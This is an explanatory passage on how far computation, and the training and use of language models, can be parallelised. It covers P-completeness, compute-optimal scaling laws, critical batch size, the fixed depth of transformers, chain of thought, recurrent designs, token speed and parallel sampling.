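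Conversely, one processor can evaluate a circuit of depth d in memory roughly proportional to d, if it recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. And if a program's memory grows only as log n, it has a polynomial number of states, so a feasible number of processors can use the doubling method on it. Computations that carry very little information from one step to the next therefore parallelise well. It is less clear whether computations do so when each step depends on a large and changing body of information.

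### What the limit means in practice

Parallel hardware can still greatly speed up the solution of P-complete problems. Finding one Rule 110 cell after 1,000 steps takes a million cell updates. About 2,000 processors can do them in 1,000 rounds, a thousand times faster than one processor. P-completeness suggests only that no parallel method will cut the 1,000 rounds to something like 10 or 100. A problem that is in NC, meanwhile, may see little speedup at ordinary sizes. For n = 1,000, (log₂ n)³ is about 990, so a parallel method that takes (log₂ n)³ steps hardly improves on a serial one that takes n.

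The theory of P-completeness describes the worst case. The difficulty of evaluating deep circuits does not affect a company that only evaluates shallow ones, and many real linear programs have a structure that lets processors divide the work. A proof of P-completeness is therefore not enough to show that a practical task is inherently serial. One would also have to show that the task's typical cases resemble the hard ones.

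An approximate answer may be much easier to compute in parallel than an exact one, depending on the problem. *A Parallel Approximation Algorithm for Positive Linear Programming* (Luby and Nisan, 1993) gave a fast parallel method that comes within any chosen percentage of the best value when all the numbers in the linear program are positive or zero. *Approximating Linear Programming Is Log-Space Complete for P* (Serna, 1991) showed that for linear programs in general, even approximation is P-complete.

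Sometimes a problem can be replaced with one that needs fewer serial steps. Liu and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Estimating the reward from an action over a fixed number of steps, rather than over the whole future, caps the serial depth. Whether this estimate is good enough depends on how much of what matters happens after those steps.

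Some problems are hard because they require so much work. Parallel processors speed these up in proportion to their number, but large cases still take too long. In the problem 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C". The work of trying all 2ⁿ combinations divides almost perfectly among processors. A processor that checks a billion combinations a second needs about two weeks for 50 variables, and a million such processors need about a second. But the same million processors need about two weeks for 70 variables, so a millionfold increase in hardware lets the search handle only 20 more variables in the same time.

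The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time any method needs to solve 3-SAT must multiply by at least some fixed factor for every variable added. OpenAI's algorithm avoids this, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, where the best methods still take roughly 2ⁿ time for n cities. It also makes no practical difference to 3-SAT. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

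Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that programs nevertheless solve many practical cases of such problems, or approximate them well. The leading solvers for problems like 3-SAT identify why a set of guesses failed and add a rule that excludes similar failures. This can save a lot of work, but it makes later steps depend on earlier ones. A thousand solvers working separately may each have to derive the same rule, so this method is harder to divide among processors than brute force.

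## Training larger models on more parallel hardware

Neural networks are trained in a series of steps that each depend on the one before, as in the leading 3-SAT solvers, but each step contains enough independent work for thousands of processors to share. For years, developers of language models have used this to train more capable models by adding processors. Their results are the strongest case for the view that more hardware produces more intelligence.

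A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns the text into a probability for every possible next token. In training, processors run the model on real text and compute the *gradient*, a list of how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. They then shift every parameter slightly to reduce the error. A *batch* is the set of examples used for one update.

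*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. A single Nvidia H100 chip would need more than nine years for that, even at its theoretical peak speed. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, according to *LIBRA* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

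### The parallel and serial parts of training

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide the work, including data, tensor and expert parallelism. In data parallelism, each group of processors has a copy of the model and handles its own share of the batch. The gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients for its examples, so the groups can compute their parts separately and then combine them. Tensor parallelism splits the large matrix multiplications inside a layer. Expert parallelism suits models that send each token to one of several sub-networks, which can sit on different processors.

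Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers of a model to different processors. If eight processors handle a batch as a single unit, seven are idle at any moment. Splitting the batch into m parts lets the processors work at the same time and reduces the idle share for s processors to (s − 1)/(s − 1 + m), which is one-ninth for eight processors and 56 parts. A newer schedule removes the idle time by postponing some gradient calculations to fill the gaps.

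Each layer still needs the output of the layer before it, and each update still starts from the parameters that the last update produced. With batches of 4 million tokens, training on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 350,000 sequential updates.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues measured how a model's error falls as it grows. Their measure, the *loss*, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss follows simple power laws. If a developer spends an amount of compute C in the best way, the loss is

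L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A loss of 2.6 would fall to 2.3. That is like going from a choice among 13 equally likely tokens to a choice among 10. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network hardly mattered.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended spending extra compute in a way that strongly favoured parallel hardware. It advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.4 times larger and the batch 1.7 times larger, but to run only 7% more updates. If that pattern continued, a billion times the compute would need less than twice as many updates.

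Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and revised this advice. They fitted the formula

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a and b are constants. L₀ is the loss that remains however large the model and the data, because text is partly unpredictable. In a later fit, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, got about 0.31 for α and 0.28 for β. As the two are so close, model and data should grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of 3.2 for ten times the compute. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

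Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice by training a model called Chinchilla with as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that under this law the avoidable part of the loss, L − L₀, is inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it and 64 times the compute halves it.

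Later work has mostly supported Hoffmann's advice. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found a faulty fit in one of Hoffmann's three methods, and the corrected version agrees better with the other two. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced one of Kaplan's steeper estimates of the best model size by copying his batch size, training schedule and method of counting parameters. This suggests that his disagreement with Hoffmann came from the experimental set-up.

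Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that, on one collection of training runs, had about a third of the error of Hoffmann's formula when extrapolated to larger models. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, warns that different fitting choices can lead to significantly different conclusions. The broad pattern is therefore better established than any particular exponent.

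### The critical batch size

A larger batch lets more processors work in parallel, but the benefit of enlarging it eventually runs out. A gradient computed from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all possible text, and averaging more examples reduces the noise. Once the estimate is accurate, further examples barely improve it.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. They calculated that an update with batch size B makes 1/(1 + Bc/B) of the progress that a noiseless update would make, where Bc is the *critical batch size*. If S is the number of updates needed to reach a given loss and Smin is the number needed with noiseless gradients, then

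S = Smin(1 + Bc/B)

The number of examples processed, E, is B times S. This equals Emin(1 + B/Bc), where Emin = Bc × Smin is the fewest examples that would be enough. Combining the two equations gives

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

At the critical batch size, both brackets equal 1, so training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. At nine times the critical batch size, the first bracket is 1/9 and the second is 9, so training takes about 1.11 times the minimum updates but ten times the minimum examples. Compared with training at the critical batch size, this uses five times as much computation to finish about 1.8 times as fast.

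| Batch size, relative to critical | Updates, relative to minimum | Examples, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 10 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 100 |

The number of updates can be written as Smin + Emin/B, which has the same form as Brent's bound, with Smin as the serial depth and Emin as the work. Surplus processors sit idle in Brent's bound, but in training they process extra examples that barely improve each update. Smin is also not a proven limit, since a better way of turning gradients into updates could lower it.

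The derivation assumes a simple training method and a smoothly curved loss, but McCandlish and colleagues found that it predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude on eight tasks. That batch ranged from tens of thousands of examples for recognising images to millions for playing the video game Dota 2.

### How the critical batch size grows

As a model improves, its remaining errors become harder to detect, so training needs more examples to determine how to change it. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured this directly in OLMo, a family of openly published models. They took saved copies of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models from various points in training and continued each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens to find the largest batch that did not raise the loss. This batch size started near zero, rose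 quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. McCandlish and colleagues had recommended estimating it indirectly from the noise in the gradient, but that estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude.

Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model by starting with a smaller batch and doubling it twice. The model needed 43% fewer updates than the original run and reached a slightly better loss. *Seesaw* (2025) reports that a similar schedule cut serial training time by about 36%.

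The critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data, rather than on model size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, varied the two separately in models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The critical batch size grew roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens, but hardly changed with model size when the amount of data was held fixed. Bergsma and colleagues found nearly the same exponent with a different set-up.

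These results make training more serial than Kaplan and colleagues expected. Under Hoffmann's advice, ten times the compute means 3.2 times the data. If the critical batch size grows as the square root of the data, both it and the number of updates rise by a factor of 1.8. A billion times the compute would need about 180 times as many updates, whereas Kaplan and colleagues predicted less than twice as many. If the batch size stays on the plateau that Merrill and colleagues saw, the number of updates grows as fast as the data. They say it is unclear whether their curve is compatible with the square-root rule.

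The formula for updates and examples may not suit current practice either. Many developers now keep the size of their adjustments constant for most of training and reduce it only at the end. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that during the constant phase, larger batches eventually reach a low loss with less data than smaller ones, which the formula rules out. In their models, which had up to 1 billion parameters, the best batch size still increased as the loss fell.

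### How fast a training run can go

A training run with lower throughput can finish sooner if it needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss. Lyu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model to a fixed loss on 64 chips. A constant batch size gave the highest throughput, 112,000 tokens a second, and the run took 127 hours. When they adjusted the batch size and the division of work together during training, throughput fell to 96,500 tokens a second, but the model needed 45% fewer tokens, so the run took 81 hours.

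Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a training run could be if it had to finish in three months with 2024 technology. Above about 10²⁸ operations, 100 times the largest run at that time, chips would increasingly have to wait for data. Above about 10³¹, the run would be impossible with any number of chips. Three months is 7.8 million seconds, so a run with 10 million updates could spend only 0.78 seconds on each. In that time, the chips must pass signals through every layer and back and then combine their gradients, and adding chips doesn't shorten the delays in those steps.

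According to one theoretical analysis, better connections between chips could raise the limits by at most a factor of 100. Going further would require much larger useful batches, or networks with fewer and wider layers. The analysis makes several optimistic assumptions, but it also assumes that training lasts three months, and a developer who can wait longer can train a larger model.

### When a model will answer many questions

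Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute. It doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which rises with the number of parameters. Developers have therefore trained smaller models on much more text. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, and Google's Gemma 7B on about 860.

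Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, also counted the compute a model uses to make several attempts at each question. A small model can make more attempts with the same compute. They compared models given equal compute for training and equal compute for answering, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters solved 50% of the questions, against 27% for one with 455 million. By their compute formula, the smaller model had about 27 attempts per question and more than 3,000 training tokens per parameter, while the larger had two attempts and about 20 tokens per parameter.

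The small models won on all eight tests, but on three of the four taken from existing benchmarks, both scored below 2%. All the models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, so the advice for large models is an extrapolation. To benefit from the correct attempt, a developer also has to recognise it.

Training a small model on more data takes more updates in sequence, though each takes less work. Whether this is slower than training a large model on less data depends on how well processors can share the work on each example. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that if the time for an update rises in proportion to the model's size, small models with extra data can reach a given loss soonest. If enough processors could carry out all of an example's operations at once, large models with less data would be faster, because they need fewer updates.

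### From prediction error to general ability

Predicting text well can require much more than grammar. A model must get the answer right to predict the last line of a calculation, and following the reasoning of an argument helps it predict the end. Kaplan and colleagues found that as models' loss fell on their training text, it also fell on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia. Chinchilla's broad improvement over Gopher suggests that lower loss brings general gains.

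A small reduction in loss can greatly improve what a model can do. Suppose a solution has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 37% of such problems, and one that gets each right 99.9% of the time solves 90%. If these percentages are also the probabilities the models assign to the correct tokens, their losses differ by less than 0.01.

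Other reductions in loss may bring no visible gain, because the average loss counts every token equally, whether it completes a common phrase or decides the answer to a problem. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that small models such as GPT-2 seem to predict the next token better than people do, yet score far below people on many tests. A model with human-level loss may therefore still lack human-level ability.

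Researchers can forecast test scores from loss if they measure the loss on the test's own answers. Roberts and colleagues do this with an S-shaped curve, in which accuracy barely changes at first, then rises steeply and levels off. But they have to fit the curve to models whose scores they already know. Scaling laws predict average error much more reliably than they predict when a model will first manage a new kind of task.

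### Hardware, algorithms and data

Recent gains on benchmarks do not show how much hardware contributed, because developers change several things between models. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same training compute. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3, without further training, when the software around it preserved more of its reasoning. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) shows that choosing more relevant training text also helps.

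Better algorithms can also make extra hardware more useful. *Muon* (2025) compares two rules for turning gradients into updates and finds that the newer one, Muon, needs 10–15% fewer tokens than the standard rule, AdamW, to reach the same loss. The advantage persists or grows with larger batches, so a developer using Muon can use more processors before returns diminish. There is then no single correct way to divide the credit between the algorithm and the processors.

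The scaling-law experiments provide cleaner evidence, since researchers keep the type of network and the source of text the same while increasing compute. They show that more parallel hardware lowers the loss, as long as the model and data grow with it. But a new model's higher benchmark score results from that effect and all the others together.

### Whether training could become more serial

Gwern argues in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* that developers should not assume training will always suit huge numbers of chips. He thinks most important problems in scientific computing are highly serial, and that deep learning is an exception that may not last. A new training method might learn so much from each example that it beats current methods even though it is hard to split across chips. Developers might return to networks that must process text in order even during training. Or a system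 might create the most useful next example and learn from it before deciding what to create next, which would make large batches of little use.

In that case, a few dozen or a few hundred chips might do all the useful work in a data centre with a million. The best hardware would be a single chip that runs each update as fast as possible. Gwern supposes that such a chip takes 1 millisecond per update and an ordinary one takes 50. A training run that takes half a year on the fast chip would then take competitors with ordinary chips 25 years.

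He puts the probability of this change below 25% and thinks a shift towards search, which usually divides well among processors, is also possible. Developers have meanwhile moved towards larger batches. Lyu and colleagues report that Llama 3's batch grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens during training, and that of MiniMax-01, a Chinese model, from 16 million to 128 million. Those figures reflect current methods, though. A method that learned as much from one well-chosen example as from a thousand random ones would leave most of the chips idle.

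## How many serial steps a neural network can take

Training a language model takes hundreds of thousands of updates in sequence, but the finished model uses only a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Adding chips doesn't change that number, and adding parameters changes it only if the developer uses them for more layers. The fixed number of layers limits what the model can compute in a single pass, and most ways around this limit give up some of the parallelism that made the model practical to train.

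### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this design step by step. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Each layer then updates every vector in two stages. First, in a stage called attention, each position takes in a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions, with larger weights for those that seem more relevant. Then a small network transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to choose the next token.

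A layer processes all positions at the same time, so a model with 80 layers runs the same 80 serial steps on a ten-word question as on a 100,000-word document. The document takes far more computation, but all of the extra computation is done in parallel.

Averaging over 100,000 positions takes only a fixed number of layers in the circuits that theorists use to study transformers. These circuits have *majority gates*, which take any number of bits and output 1 if more than half of them are 1. Such gates can count, and a fixed number of layers of them can add up any quantity of numbers. If each operation could combine only two values, adding n numbers would take log₂ n rounds.

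TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits with majority gates can solve using a number of gates polynomial in the input length n and a depth that doesn't depend on n. If a transformer's numbers have about log n bits of precision, a few layers of gates can reproduce each of its layers, so everything it can compute in one pass is in TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) cites a proof that such circuits match the output of standard attention to within an exponentially small error. Widening the model adds gates to each layer but not more layers, so the model stays in TC⁰ as long as its width is polynomial in n.

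### Five people swapping rooms

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) gave language models a puzzle that shows where fixed depth probably fails. Five people each have a room, and a document lists up to 1,000 room swaps, each between two of them. The model must work out who ends up in which room.

Someone with a pencil would follow the swaps one at a time. Parallel processors can finish 1,000 swaps in ten rounds by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This works because two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement. The problem is therefore in NC and is not inherently serial. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list of swaps, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

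Some tracking problems have a shortcut. If a document lists 1,000 flips of a light switch, a circuit only has to count them and check whether the total is odd. More elaborate counting can track up to four people swapping rooms, but nobody knows how to reduce the problem to counting for five. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the five-person problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with polynomial size and a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. If a fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuit of majority gates could track five people through any number of swaps, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

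Complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but Lee still treated this as a conjecture in November 2026. The proof that VP ≠ VNP provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, according to Computational Complexity. If the conjecture holds, the number of layers needed to follow N rearrangements exactly grows with N. *T²MLR* (2026) puts the requirement at a multiple of log N, and the shallowest solution that transformers are known to learn has about log₂ N layers.

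### Fewer layers and more width

Unlimited width would remove the problem. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a three-layer network can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough. The room puzzle, in which five people can rearrange themselves in 120 ways, shows how wide that might be. As with Rule 110, a larger lookup table can replace some of the rounds. If the table had an entry for every possible sequence of four rearrangements, a layer could combine four at once instead of two. A list of 1,000 would then take five rounds, but the table would need 120⁴ entries, or about 207 million.

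| Rearrangements combined at once | Rounds for a list of 1,000 | Entries in the lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 14,400 |
| 4 | 5 | 207 million |
| 10 | 3 | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| 32 | 2 | 3 × 10⁶⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10²⁰⁷⁹ |

It is practical to halve the depth once, but not twice. Liu and colleagues add that a network with exponentially many weights would also need exponentially many examples to train. They mention a similar tradeoff in predicting a long series of events. A machine can guess the whole series at random and check all its steps at once. The check is shallow, but the expected number of guesses before one is consistent grows exponentially with the length of the series.

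### Chain of thought

A language model has a fixed number of layers, but it can take more serial steps by writing intermediate text, called a *chain of thought*. It adds each token it produces to its input and runs again, so later steps can build on earlier ones. If a model with 80 layers writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its longest possible chain of dependent steps grows from 80 layers to 80,000.

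The model gains extra depth by writing its results as tokens. Attention in any layer can use only what earlier positions computed in the layers below, so a conclusion reached in the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only as a written token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 17 bits, so a larger result needs several tokens. In the room puzzle, the model can write down who is where after each swap. A few layers are enough to compute each new line, because it depends only on the previous line and the next swap.

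Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), proved that the problems a transformer can solve with a chain of thought depend on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n. With about log n steps, it can solve only problems that a program could solve using memory proportional to log n. Those problems all have fast parallel methods, so a chain of thought this short does not let a transformer solve any inherently serial problem. With a number of steps proportional to n, it can track any system with a fixed number of states, including the five people and their rooms. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, according to the summary of their work in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026).

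Li and colleagues showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer that writes T steps can simulate any circuit of T gates. At each step, it uses attention to look up one gate's input values, then writes the gate's output. It can therefore solve the circuit value problem, which is P-complete. Two layers are enough for circuits of any polynomial size, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), so nearly all the computation's depth can come from the written steps.

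This construction writes one token for each gate, so a circuit with a million gates takes a million steps even if it is only 20 gates deep. Writing out tokens is therefore a slow way to solve a problem that is wide and shallow. The theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal leave open how well training would find them.

### Loops, recurrence and hidden states

A *looped transformer* sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times. More passes add depth without adding parameters. Ten passes through a suitable block could combine 1,000 room swaps in pairs. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) reports that looped designs have begun to scale to general-purpose language models. But a model that always makes eight passes still has a fixed depth, so the number of passes has to grow with the problem.

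Other models reason in hidden states, passing vectors from step to step instead of tokens. A vector can hold much more information than a token. Some of these models produce the vectors one after another, as in written reasoning. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* proposes refining a fixed set of vectors in parallel, so that the serial depth depends on the number of refinements and not on the number of vectors.

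*Recurrent networks*, which are older than transformers, read one token at a time and update a stored state, so their depth grows with the length of the text. During training, each update has to wait for the previous one, so most of a large cluster would be idle. Recurrent networks also have to fit everything they have read into a state of fixed size, which makes them poor at looking up details. *T²MLR* adds recurrence to the middle layers of a transformer to combine depth that grows with the text and the transformer's ability to look up details.

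Linear recurrent networks avoid most of the waiting. Each token multiplies the state by a matrix and adds something to it. Processors can combine these updates in pairs, as with the room swaps, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. What the network can keep track of depends on its matrices. According to the summary in *M²RNN* (2026), networks that use the same matrix for every token, or that only rescale each number in the state separately, can't solve the five-object problem, but networks whose matrices depend on the token and mix the numbers can. Letting an update reverse the sign of part of the state also helps.

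Experiments mostly agree with the theory. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers did not fully learn to follow swaps between variables, even at the lengths they had trained on. Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent design, learned to follow them, and the version that allows sign reversals still worked at about ten times the training length. When updates only overwrote a variable or added to it, Gated DeltaNet succeeded at every length. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) found the same difference between linear recurrent networks and transformers when the swaps appeared as computer code. But linear networks could do worse than ordinary recurrent ones if some of the updates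 were hidden.

The best linear networks can therefore solve problems thought to lie outside TC⁰, and parallel hardware can still train them efficiently. But a fixed number of these layers needs only a logarithmic number of rounds, so the networks stay within NC and can't solve an inherently serial problem in a single pass.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

The Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many problems requires longer chains of dependent steps. Liu and colleagues think four kinds of problem are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many bodies, making decisions in sequence and answering mathematical questions.

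For moving bodies, the argument uses idealised billiard balls, which can be arranged with walls so that their collisions carry out any computation. Predicting the collisions exactly is therefore as hard as running an arbitrary program. The argument extends to video. A model that stores the position and speed of every object can predict the next frame in one short step. If it has not kept this information for an object that has rolled behind a wall, it has to work through the motion since the object was last visible. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be why generated videos often break the laws of physics.

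In sequential decisions, the reward for the hundredth move depends on the 99 before it. Running many trial games at once gives a less noisy average, but the moves within each game still have to happen in order. Approximation may not help either, because Liu and colleagues constructed decision problems in which even a nearly optimal policy is inherently serial. They also cite an experiment in which a network with 8 layers of 256 units controlled a simulated humanoid better than one with 4 layers of 4,096, which had over 100 times as many connections between its hidden layers. This is good evidence that depth can help more than width, but a gain from four extra layers doesn't show that the number of serial steps must grow with the problem.

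The argument about mathematical questions is the weakest of the four, because the arithmetic in school problems usually parallelises well. Finding the right approach to a hard problem may well be serial, but Liu and colleagues do not prove this.

They also sort common designs by whether they can solve inherently serial problems. The second column here adds what determines the depth of each.

| Design | What its serial depth depends on | Can it solve inherently serial problems? |
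|---|---|---|
| Simple layered network | Number of layers | No |
| Transformer, one pass | Number of layers | No |
| State-space model such as Mamba, a type of linear recurrent network | Number of layers | No |
| Ordinary recurrent network | Length of the input | Yes |
| Repeated layers | Number of repeats | Yes |
| Transformer with chain of thought | Number of tokens written | Yes |
| Diffusion model with a TC⁰ core | Fixed, however many steps it runs | No |

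The last row is Liu and colleagues' own theorem about diffusion models. A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and refines it into an image or a text over many sequential steps. If a diffusion model with a core network in TC⁰ can solve a problem with high probability, even given infinitely many steps, then the problem is itself in TC⁰. The extra steps therefore don't add the depth needed to solve problems outside TC⁰.

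The proof depends on how quickly the refinement converges. After T steps the error is at most proportional to d/T, where d is roughly the number of independent ways the output can vary. For an answer of fixed size, d does not grow with the input, so a fixed number of steps gets close enough to the final result. Each step passes through a fixed number of layers, so the total depth is also fixed. In practice, image quality levels off at around 300 steps, and one diffusion language model predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

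The theorem does not apply if the output becomes more complex as the problem grows, so a diffusion model that writes out longer reasoning for longer problems might avoid the limit. A diffusion model might also avoid it if its core network were trained with a different objective, because it could then use its steps as an ordinary loop.

### Whether real models reach the limit

The theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, but a real model has a *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once. Lee's longest inputs filled a window of 262,140 tokens with about 43,700 rearrangements. Combining those in pairs takes 16 rounds, and large language models commonly have several dozen layers, so in principle they have enough depth to follow any list of rearrangements that fits in such a window.

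They still fail, even on much shorter lists. Without visible reasoning, a model with 27 billion parameters gave the right result for only 3 of 100 lists of two rearrangements. It usually copied the second rearrangement as its answer. Combining two rearrangements takes only one round, so the model had enough layers but had not learned to do it in a single pass. When it could write out its reasoning, it got 96 of 100 right. Lee also warns that the theoretical bound does not explain errors on finite inputs.

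Trained networks often learn shortcuts that work on inputs as long as those in training but fail on longer ones. In the experiments with 275-million-parameter models, transformers with a common way of encoding position handled the easier kinds of tracking up to about ten times their training length, then got worse. Such a shortcut may be enough if the inputs stay short. A rough answer may also be enough. For example, finding the pressure of a gas doesn't require tracing each collision.

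Models that write out their steps can follow long chains, but not reliably. The 27-billion-parameter model kept a fully correct record for 23 of 25 lists of 64 rearrangements, but for only one of four lists of 256. Lee also gave ten recent models five documents with 1,000 swaps each. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five by reasoning, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 solved four, Grok 4.7 solved one, and the other four models solved none. Sonnet used about 3,100 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps and 27,700 for 1,000, or around 30 per swap in both cases. This fits the theory that the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the list. However, five documents are a small sample. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also found that Opus 5.5, two versions of GPT-6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all fell to chance on its harder tracking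 problems once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

A model can also leave the serial part to an ordinary program. Lee asked seven models only to list the swaps, 50 lines at a time, and a small program applied them in order. All seven then solved every document, including the four models that had solved none by reasoning alone. With the requests running in parallel, Sonnet's median time for 1,000 swaps fell from 136 seconds to 10. The same requests would have taken about 83 seconds one after another, so most of the gain came from reading in parallel. A task that looks serial may therefore consist mostly of reading that can be split among processors, followed by a short calculation. The reading in this task did not need a network either, because a simple text-matching program also solved every document.

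### Tokens per second

If a problem needs a long chain of thought, the time needed to solve it depends on how fast the model writes. Dividing Lee's median token counts by the median times gives roughly 200 tokens a second for Sonnet 5.5, 150 for Opus 5.5 and 50 for GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures slightly underestimate writing speed because the times include reading the document. At 200 tokens a second, a chain of a million tokens takes 83 minutes.

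To produce one token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and it uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition. Fetching takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the chip can produce the next token for dozens of users in nearly the same time as for one. This raises throughput with almost no loss of speed, until the separate records the chip keeps for each conversation take up too much of its memory traffic.

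Speeding up a single user's stream is harder. Suppose one chip needs 20 milliseconds per token to fetch all the weights, which allows 50 tokens a second. An operator can divide the weights among several chips so that each fetches only a share, but the chips must combine their results in every layer before the next layer can start. Suppose these exchanges add 2 milliseconds per token, however many chips take part. Ten chips then need 4 milliseconds per token and produce 250 tokens a second. A hundred chips need 2.2 milliseconds and produce about 455, and no number of chips can exceed 500. If each of the hundred chips instead ran its own copy of the model, they would produce 5,000 tokens a second in total, but each stream would still run at 50.

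Some serial steps can become parallel ones. In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass, as it would process a prompt. It keeps those that match what it would have written. This works well for predictable text but saves little time when each token is hard to guess.

Liu and colleagues give the Cerebras CS-3 as an example of the faster hardware they want. It is built around one chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with very fast memory on the chip. In the example above, a machine that both fetched the weights and combined results ten times faster would write text ten times faster, even when serving only one user.

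## Longer reasoning against more attempts

Extra chips do little to speed up a single stream of text, but they can generate many streams at once. A developer who wants to use more compute on one hard question can either let the model reason for longer or use *parallel sampling*, which means generating many independent answers and keeping one.

### Coverage

*Coverage* is the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct, whether or not anyone picks it out. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the coverage is

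1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If it solves the problem only one time in 10,000, that chance is 1%.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Suppose a model has a 4% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a test, and can never solve the problems in the other half. Its average success rate is 2%, but 100 attempts per problem cover only 49% of the test, and no number of attempts can cover more than half. Coverage of a whole test therefore tends to rise quickly at first, then slow down as only the hardest problems remain. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gains from running more independent agents on long tasks soon level off, even when a program can score every attempt.

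### Recognising a correct answer

Coverage equals accuracy only if something can pick out the correct answer. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs, and tests catch many faulty programs, but most questions have no reliable check.

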